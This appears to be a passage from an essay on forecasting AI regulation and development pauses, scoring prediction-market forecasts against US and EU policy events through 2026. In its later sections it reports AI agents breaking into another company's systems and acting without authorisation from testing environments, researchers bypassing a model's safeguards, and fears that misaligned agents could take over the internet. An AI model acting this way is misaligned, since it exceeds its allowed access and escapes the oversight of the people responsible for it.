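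Some of Kingdon's policy windows open on a known date, such as when a programme expires or a new president takes office. For the others, a forecaster can check whether a detailed proposal already exists and who is promoting it, since officials in a hurry usually choose from what is available. One successful reform can also make similar reforms more likely. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, forecasters had reason to raise the probability of further deregulation, and Congress deregulated trucking and railways in 1980.

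The idea is much easier to apply to the past than to the future. After an accident, a historian can say that it opened a window if a law passed, or that the window never opened or nobody used it in time if no law did. Because the theory fits either outcome, these explanations don't test it. A proper test would define the triggers in advance, such as all industrial accidents that kill at least 50 people, and count how many led to new laws within a year.

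A study that included only the tragedies that led to new laws would exaggerate how reliably tragedies lead to legislation. American gun policy provides an example of each outcome. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Despite intense public attention, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate the following April, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Congress passed a more modest gun law the next month.

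The failure after Sandy Hook also shows how veto points can stop a popular proposal. Suppose a bill must pass five independent stages and normally has a 50% chance at each. Its overall chance of passing is about 3%. If a crisis raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. The bill is then more than five times as likely to pass, but it will still probably fail. Its chance would be higher if the crisis made the stages tend to succeed or fail together, but a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect that.

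### Punctuated equilibrium

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains how the same institutions can produce both long calm and sudden change. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontologists, who use it for long periods in which species barely change, interrupted by rapid evolution. They argue that small groups of specialists control most policy and share a favourable view of it. Other politicians leave them alone because nobody can attend to everything. When critics change a policy's image, they can take it to new "venues" such as courts, state governments or rival committees. Each victory attracts more critics, which speeds up change.

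American nuclear power is one example. In the 1950s, a single agency promoted and regulated it, overseen by a congressional committee that supported the industry. Critics then took safety complaints to courts and state regulators. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so a forecaster who waited for an accident before predicting change would have missed much of it.

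Budgets allow a broader test because governments set them every year, in numbers. In *Policy Punctuations*, Jones, Baumgartner and James True (1998) calculated yearly percentage changes in inflation-adjusted US budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, for categories such as higher education and ground transport from 1947 to 1995. They found far more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer moderate ones than a normal curve allows. If budgets responded in proportion to many independent pressures, the changes should roughly follow a normal curve.

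Researchers measure this shape with kurtosis. They take each change's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power and average the results. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value usually means a taller peak and fatter tails. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen (2003) compared 15 datasets, including election results, stock market returns, laws and budgets. All had higher kurtosis than a normal curve, and kurtosis was generally higher where institutions made action harder. They attribute this to friction, meaning that rules and limited attention hold back small responses until the pressure is great enough to force a large one.

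Most of the series fitted a "double-exponential" curve. Comparing this with a normal curve of the same standard deviation shows what the difference means for a forecast:

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Normal curve | Double-exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | 8% | 13% |
| More than 1 | 32% | 24% |
| More than 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| More than 4 | 0.006% | 0.35% |

A forecaster who wrongly assumed a normal curve would overestimate how often changes exceed one standard deviation, but greatly underestimate how often the largest changes occur. The budget data had even fatter tails than the double-exponential curve. With tails this fat, a few extreme years can determine the measured kurtosis, so the ranking of institutions is more informative than any single value.

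In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern beyond the United States, in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Local government budgets were less prone to jumps than national ones.

High kurtosis doesn't prove that every policy alternates between calm and upheaval. For example, 90% of programmes might have budget changes with a standard deviation of 5%, and the other 10% a standard deviation of 50%, with each group following a normal curve. Pooling them would give a kurtosis of about 25, even though no programme departs from its own usual pattern. Percentages can also exaggerate change in small programmes, since an increase from $1 million to $5 million counts as 400%.

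Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the order of events, so shuffling the yearly budget changes wouldn't affect it. The budget distributions therefore can't show whether pressure builds during calm periods, making a jump more likely the longer nothing happens. Someone who thinks AI regulation is "overdue" needs separate evidence that the hazard rate rises with time.

### What jumps imply for a forecast

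A short period of political calm is weak evidence that the calm will continue. If a field has a 5% chance of a major new law each year, it will go ten years without one about 60% of the time. If the yearly chance is 1%, it will do so about 90% of the time. Ten quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by only 1.5 to 1. Forty quiet years favour it by about 5 to 1, so a long calm is real evidence of a low rate unless conditions have changed. AI policy has a short history, so its few years without a major federal law in the United States are weak evidence about the rate.

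Abruptness by itself can even make change less likely before a given deadline. Suppose a country averages one major technology law per decade. If each year has an independent 10% chance of one law, the chance of a decade with none is 35%. Now suppose laws come in bursts of three, with a 1 in 30 chance of a burst each year. The average is still one law per decade, but the chance of a decade with none is 71%. A forecaster who learned only that laws come in bursts should lower her probability of at least one passing in the next ten years from 65% to 29%. She should also raise her probability of three passing in a single year and, once a first law passes, quickly raise her probability of more.

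A low forecast of AI regulation can be correct even if policy changes in jumps. But jumps make the size and timing of change more uncertain, which is a reason to prepare for a wider range of outcomes and to revise forecasts quickly when an opportunity for policy change arises.

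## Forecasting rapid AI regulation

The third premise of the argument is that AI policy can change abruptly, and events from 2024 to 2026 support it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in a day, the US House voted to stop states from regulating AI and the Senate undid that within weeks, and the US government forced two leading AI models off the market overnight. But some of these changes increased regulation while others reduced it, and forecasters had given some of them a good chance. The strongest federal actions of 2026 also didn't count under most forecasting questions about AI regulation.

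### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The repeal was sudden but surprised few people who followed the subject. Trump had promised it during his campaign, and Fortune (2024) reported three days after the election that experts considered it the most obvious step he would take on AI. A campaigner quoted by Fortune (2025) said that federal agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies by the end of Trump's first week in office.

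Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether anyone would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. Its 31 forecasters last gave this an 88.5% chance, which probably reflects Trump's election victory and reveals little about what they thought when the question opened in January 2024. Someone who gave Trump an even chance of winning at that time, and a 95% chance of revoking the order if he won, would have put the probability of Trump revoking it at 47.5%. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) opened four days after the election and asked whether Trump would repeal or modify the order before May 2025. Both questions resolved yes.

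The next reversal preserved the status quo, in which states could regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July, according to the background to a Manifold market, and the bill became law without it three days later. A forecaster who took the House vote as a sign that the ban was close to becoming law would have expected too much change.

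State of AI, a yearly report that includes grades for its past predictions, had forecast an executive order against state AI laws. Trump signed one on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court rather than trying to nullify them directly, and he made exceptions for child safety, data centre permits and state procurement. The forecast was right that he would target state laws but less accurate about how far he would go.

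### Two California bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed strict obligations on developers of large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to decide on it. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from before his decision, compared the prediction market's estimate of about 50% with a base rate of about 15% for vetoes. One participant suggested that Newsom was an unusually visible target and had presidential ambitions. Another had seen no evidence, apart from the market, that the chance was above 15%.

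By 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance to a veto, 17% to Newsom signing the bill, and 6% to him doing neither. The bill would have become law automatically if he did neither, so these forecasts implied a 23% chance of a new law. Newsom vetoed the bill after strong opposition from Silicon Valley and senior figures in his own party, but he signed 17 other AI bills, according to Linklaters.

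Most bills that reach a governor become law, so the base rate for SB 1047 favored change. A forecaster who used it would have given the bill an 85% chance and received a Brier score of 0.72. The market's earlier forecast scored 0.25, and its later one 0.05. Bills that a powerful industry opposes were a better comparison than all bills, even without a precise veto rate for them.

On 29 September 2025, a year after California rejected a frontier AI law, Newsom signed SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public while supporting innovation. Sixteen days earlier, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* had stood at 52%, close to even odds. Only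 13 people had traded in it, with play money, so the figure is a rough guide to expectations.

### Rules that arrive on a schedule

Europe's main legislative change was already well advanced when forecasters considered it. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, asked Metaculus users whether the European Union's AI law would cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The question opened in October 2023 and resolved yes in July 2024, with a final forecast of 99%. The law's text was settled by then, so the final forecast is not evidence that anyone foresaw the outcome when the question opened.

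The question also left out when the rules would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, many of which were due to start in August 2026. A forecaster could be right to assign a 99% probability to the law's content and still be too confident that it would take effect on time.

### No federal law in 2025

People who expected Congress to pass no AI regulation in 2025 were right. In January, four early forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* put the chance of a law before 2026 at 5%. The much larger crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative put it at 1% with 26 days left, the same as in early June. The RAND forecasters had given Congress almost no chance for half a year, rather than simply lowering their estimates as the deadline approached.

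This success is weak evidence that 1% was the right number. If the true chance had been 5%, Congress would still have passed no such law 95% of the time, so the outcome favours 1% over 5% by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. It does count heavily against the view that a federal law was likely that year.

### The order of June 2026

In early May 2026, news reports said the White House was considering an executive order to have the government vet new AI models before release. Kalshi's contract on whether Trump would order a federal review by the end of the year rose from 37% to 66% on 5 May and fell to 48% the next day, according to Octagon AI (2026). By 9 May, traders put the chance of an order at 18% before June, 38% before July and 55% before 2027.

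Those three prices imply a hazard rate that falls after June. If Trump had not acted by the end of May, the chance of an order in June was 24%, which is (0.38 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18). If June also passed without an order, the chance over the remaining six months was 27%, or about 5% a month. Traders evidently thought the order would come soon or probably not at all, much as one would expect during a policy window.

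The White House scheduled a signing ceremony for 21 May for an executive order on government review of AI models, then postponed it over worries about American competitiveness. Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. The signed order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30 and lets developers choose whether to submit their models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits three senior officials with reviving the order after Trump pulled it, despite opposition from his adviser David Sacks. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thought the order was a mistake, called the safety camp's win "surprising".

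The delay greatly affected forecasters' scores. Trades listed by Struct show that Polymarket's contract for an order by 31 May ended at about a tenth of a cent, and those who sold at that price were right by two days. A forecaster who gave 18% for May received a Brier score of 0.03. If Trump had signed a qualifying order at the planned ceremony, the same forecast would have scored 0.67, even though the forecaster's understanding of White House politics would have been just as good.

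It was also unclear whether the order was what traders were betting on. Polymarket required an action creating "a federal process for reviewing or approving" the release of new models, and said that non-binding statements would not qualify. Trump's order sets up reviews before release, but companies can decline them. The day after he signed it, the contract with a 30 June deadline was trading at about 25 cents, according to Struct. If traders had been sure that the order qualified, the price would have been close to a dollar. Nearly four weeks later, Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* showed the contract with a 31 July deadline at 59 cents, in very thin trading.

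The law firm King & Spalding calls the order the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance up to that point. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. A forecaster who anticipated a major shift in AI policy could therefore have seen it happen and still been unsure whether she had won her bet.

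### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after signing that voluntary order, the administration imposed mandatory restrictions on the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 to the public in early June, with safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. According to Kalshi, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned US officials on 11 June. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

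The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the reported bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

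No market on a forced withdrawal is known to have existed before the letter. Kalshi later opened a market on when access would return, and about five days into the ban its traders gave a 57% chance of a return before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. The government lifted the controls late on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Because the change came so close to midnight, a few hours could decide how a contract with a 1 July deadline resolved.

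Traders were therefore roughly right about how long the ban would last, but that isn't evidence of whether they would have foreseen it. A forecaster in May had some warning signs. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Trump had ordered civilian agencies to stop using its models, but a judge blocked the order. Those events were good reason to raise the probability of further federal action against the company, but little reason to expect this ban, which depended on a discovery by another company's researchers and a telephone call.

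After the US government removed public access to an Anthropic AI model, traders thought it could happen again. In early July, those in Orrery's market *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* put the chance of a second removal before the end of the year at 31%, or about 6% a month. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

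If a forecasting platform had asked in May whether Anthropic's best public model would be available to US customers on 31 July, the correct answer would have been yes, even though the government had made the model unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks in between.

### The September accord

That summer AI companies had a run of serious safety failures, and in September several of their leaders publicly called for slower development (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

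Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the safety failures. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", however, which leaves room for stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

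On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

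The safety failures produced a response within months, as some people expected, but not the binding law that others expected. A single forecast would have scored both groups the same, as correct if it was for "a major government response" and as wrong if it was for "new regulation."

### What a 21% forecast covered

The outcome of the Metaculus question on a 2026 AI safety statute or executive order depends heavily on the question's wording. The question resolves yes only if the measure includes a safety requirement tied to a model's general capability. The criteria quoted by Metaculus list examples such as required safety evaluations, incident reports, limits on deployment and access controls, and exclude rules on privacy, copyright and government purchasing.

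Read literally, none of the three main federal actions of 2026 meets this test:

- The June executive order asks developers to submit models for review but does not require it.
- The Anthropic directive was compulsory and restricted access, but it was an export-control letter from the Commerce Department, issued under existing powers.
- The September accord is a set of voluntary pledges. Trump did sign an executive order about AI on the same day, but it told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

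Forecasters seem to have read the criteria this way. The 21% forecast on Metaculus came after the June order and the Anthropic directive, and the question would have resolved yes if either had clearly counted. Metaculus listed the "watered down" order as a factor that made a yes less likely, and the government's request to OpenAI as one that made it more likely.

Estimates on this question apparently fell during the months in which federal policy changed most. A copy on Manifold, which will resolve according to Metaculus's decision, stood at 37% in January, though only three people had traded on it. Another copy stood at 26% in May. An automated trader there put the chance at 12% in the spring, then raised it to 45% when reports appeared of an order requiring models to be proven safe before release. The order that was issued made participation voluntary, so the trader had correctly predicted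 an order but overestimated its force.

The question runs to the end of December, and a late statute or order could still resolve it to "yes". But a developer who had read 21% as the chance that the federal government would interfere with an AI release in 2026 would have been badly misled, because the government had already done so. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) were writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposal to require federal approval before release would in effect make the administration's current approach official. If they are right, the United States may end the year with something close to a licensing system in practice, while the question of whether it adopted any safety requirement resolves to "no".

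Forecasters who read criteria closely can profit from this. On another Manifold market, about licensing or vetting rules for models as capable as Mythos, an automated trader bet "no" when the market probability was about 35%, because it put the chance at only 15% to 18%. It noted that the market's criteria excluded the most likely actions, such as executive orders. Its low estimate was about whether those criteria would be met, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast of government inaction.

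Loose criteria can produce the opposite mistake. Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill before 2027 requires a signed federal law, but a ban on using AI in one application, such as talking to customers, would be enough, according to the rules in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. The forced withdrawal of a model with hundreds of millions of users does not count. The price was 30% in mid-May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 9% on 3 June. Trading was thin enough that a few people could have caused much of that fall.

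A statute is one of several ways the government could constrain AI developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 5% for a statute, 15% for a binding executive order, 20% for an action by a single agency and 40% for a voluntary agreement. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 61%, but someone who looked only at the forecast for a statute would see 5%.

### Congress in December 2026

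By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
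| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive, with no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Still a discussion draft |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift". Six months earlier, the leading proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have required regular outside audits of frontier developers, but also blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer called it the best AI safety bill yet but said it would probably not pass, because Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical.

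The bills that members of Congress are willing to propose have therefore changed quickly, while the law has not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Senator John Kennedy, who was promoting his own bill to require companies to build an AI "kill switch", said that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He told them the same was likely true of the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

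Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use those weeks to push through a bill of their choosing. But in October, a reported proposal by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar appeared to be far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, though sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress. Forecasts for the end of 2026 and the end of 2027 should therefore differ by much more than the extra year alone would suggest.

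### Scoring the events together

The table lists the main events beside forecasts made before them. "None matched" means the table has no dated earlier forecast for that event, though one may exist.

| Event | Date | Earlier forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act covers foundation models | July 2024 | 99% (last figure) | Yes |
| California's SB 1047 becomes law | September 2024 | 23% (about ten days before) | No |
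| Biden's AI order revoked or amended | January 2025 | 88.5% (last figure) | Yes |
| Senate removes the ban on state AI laws | July 2025 | None matched | Yes |
| California passes an AI safety law | September 2025 | 52% (16 days before) | Yes |
| Congress passes a law regulating AI in 2025 | December 2025 | 1% (from June) | No |
| Trump orders a federal review of new models by end of 2026 | June 2026 | 55% (about three weeks before) | Unclear, because the review is voluntary |
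| Government forces Anthropic's models off the market | June 2026 | None matched | Yes, for about three weeks |
| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | None matched | Yes, but voluntary |

These cases show that AI policy can change within days, either towards regulation or away from it. Forecasters do not always dismiss such changes. Traders gave California's second bill and a federal review roughly even odds.

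The sample is too small to show whether forecasters have status quo bias, because only five rows have both a forecast and a clear answer. The average forecast probability of change in those rows is 53%, and change happened in three of the five (60%), so the forecasts were 7 percentage points too low on average. Chance would often produce a larger gap even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the events were independent.

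The result also depends on how a single event, the June order, is classified. Adding it as a yes makes the bias −14 points, while adding it as a no makes the bias +3 points, in which case forecasters appear to have expected slightly too much change.

The list consists mostly of events that made news, so it also leaves out the many proposals that failed without coverage. If forecasters had given each of the eleven bills that cleared committee a 5% chance of becoming law and none does, adding those bills to the original five rows would change the average from −7 points to +1.

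Events without a matched forecast could have an even larger effect in the other direction. If forecasters in May had given the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models a 2% chance, adding that one event to the original five rows would move the bias from −7 points to −22. Sudden actions like this are the hardest to include in a test because few people think to write questions about them beforehand.

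## Forecasting an AI moratorium or slowdown

People have written forecasting questions about a pause in AI development since 2023, so this subject has more early forecasts to check than most events of 2026. Forecasters gave nearly every kind of pause a low chance. So far they have been right about companies agreeing to stop together, which hasn't happened. Their forecasts look too low for a single company pausing some of its own work, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had done by the start of September 2026.

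### Four kinds of halt

A headline about an "AI pause" can refer to any of four events:

1. A company pauses some of its own work.
2. Several companies agree on a slower pace.
3. A government forbids some kinds of development.
4. Countries halt development worldwide.

A company's managers can pause its work without anyone else's consent, and they may have promised in advance to do so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development once a model posed a "Critical" risk. A forecaster could therefore multiply the chance that a model reaches that level by the chance that the company would then keep its promise. If those chances were 40% and 50% for 2026, to use invented figures, the chance of a pause for this reason would be 20%.

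An agreement among competitors is harder because each company loses ground if the others cheat. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the best-known precedent, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere in July 1974 to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. Those scientists had little money at stake, since the biotechnology industry barely existed.

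Governments have halted research too, usually by withholding money. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous, and it resumed funding them in December 2017. A funding halt doesn't bind a company that pays for its own research. The June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models did bind a company, but it restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic could still train new ones.

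A worldwide halt requires rival powers to trust each other or verify each other's compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, using verification to compensate for the lack of trust. The nearest historical case is the nuclear test moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in November 1958. No treaty backed it, France tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

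Other proposals never took effect. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s called for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Most Americans supported a freeze in polls, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of one in May 1983. President Reagan opposed the freeze, the Senate rejected it, and neither superpower froze its arsenal.

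| Proposed halt | Who had to stop | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
| Some bird flu experiments | Scientists | January 2012 to January 2013 | 12 months (60 days planned) |
| US funding for some virus research | One government's grantees | October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months |
| Nuclear tests | Three governments | November 1958 to September 1961 | 34 months |
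| Nuclear freeze | Two governments | Proposed from 1980 | Never began |
| Training of the largest AI models | All AI companies | Proposed March 2023 | Never began |

This table doesn't provide a base rate, because people remember the halts that happened and forget most of those that were only proposed. It is more useful for estimating how long a halt might last. The halts that began lasted between seven months and a little over three years, and the bird flu researchers paused their work for six times as long as they had planned.

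The last row refers to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company that year. No leading company paused its training. Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

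### Forecasts made before September 2026

Several of the questions were about individual companies. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users, in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". The answer was no for all three.

A later, stricter Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), covered a halt to training runs "above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5% in June 2025. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a play-money copy that would resolve the same way, had stood at 12% in about late 2024. Under the criteria reproduced there, a pause of any length would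 count. None of the three companies announced one in time, so the lower forecast scored better.

The lack of pauses in those years was weaker evidence about the future than it seemed. Three companies went from September 2023, when the earlier of these two questions opened, to the end of 2025 without a pause, which is about seven company-years. If each company had a 10% chance of pausing in any year, there would still be no pauses over that period about half the time. If four companies decide independently, the same rate gives a 34% chance that at least one pauses in a given year.

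Kalshi offered a much broader, real-money contract. Under its *AIPAUSE* terms, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". In early June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13% for a pause before 2027. OpenAI announced a pause in August. If it meets the contract's terms, as their wording suggests, the 13% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.76.

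A similar Manifold question, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% in May, though only three people had traded on it. The company had to have a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion, and it had to take a concrete step mainly for safety. It was doubtful that OpenAI qualified, because it had no publicly traded shares. Anthropic clearly qualified once it went public in November, eleven days before it announced a delay of its own.

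Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) concerned a joint commitment, before 2026, to "constrain their AI's capabilities". The forecast from 58 people was 10%, and the labs do not appear to have issued such a statement. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes the possibility of a pause of at least a month involving frontier companies. Its creator explained that this means "an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities", and that a month without new models would not count. By early December the companies had made no such agreement.

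A related question listed in 2025 beside another copy of *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* showed a 5% chance that an international pause on training would be in effect on 1 January 2028. The answer would be no even if a pause began and ended before that date.

Metaculus also asked *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, which required one of the CEOs to "publicly commit to specific limitations" on the autonomy of their company's AI systems. In July 2026, 96 forecasters gave this a 10% chance. Two months later, the heads of the leading AI companies said something broader and less specific, and nobody is known to have asked forecasters how likely that was.

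### From the first pauses to the call of 12 September

The call to slow down came as a surprise, but it had precursors. In July, employees of leading AI companies released a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its page lists 1,386 signatories, including the prominent researchers Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

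That month OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Forlini reports that this was the company's first pause in AI development for safety reasons, and that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks) remained on hold. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. The company had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which it had promised to pause.

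Anthropic at first took the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the paused training was also reinforcement learning, and that the agents had acted on the internet from testing environments.

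On Saturday 12 September, leaders of four rival AI companies backed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

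Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the July break-in showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
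- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman soon clarified too that progress should be slower than it could be but would continue. So the four men had called for the second kind of event on the list above, and explicitly not for a stop. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that "merely pacing the frontier more carefully" would not adequately limit the long-term risk.

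### The response in Washington and in the polls

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

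David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down voluntarily if their unreleased models frightened them, and said that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted rules that would hold back competitors. Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop rather than ask for regulation. Forecasters could check whether companies slowed down, because a company that believed its own warning could act on it without a law. But this isn't a fair test of everything Amodei proposed. He argued that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A company acting alone would also lose ground to its American rivals.

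Voters' views were closer to the companies' than to Trump's. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, collect several September polls. In one, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's called this almost certain. In another, 60% wanted the country to slow AI development for safety even if China got ahead. 60% also thought AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers.

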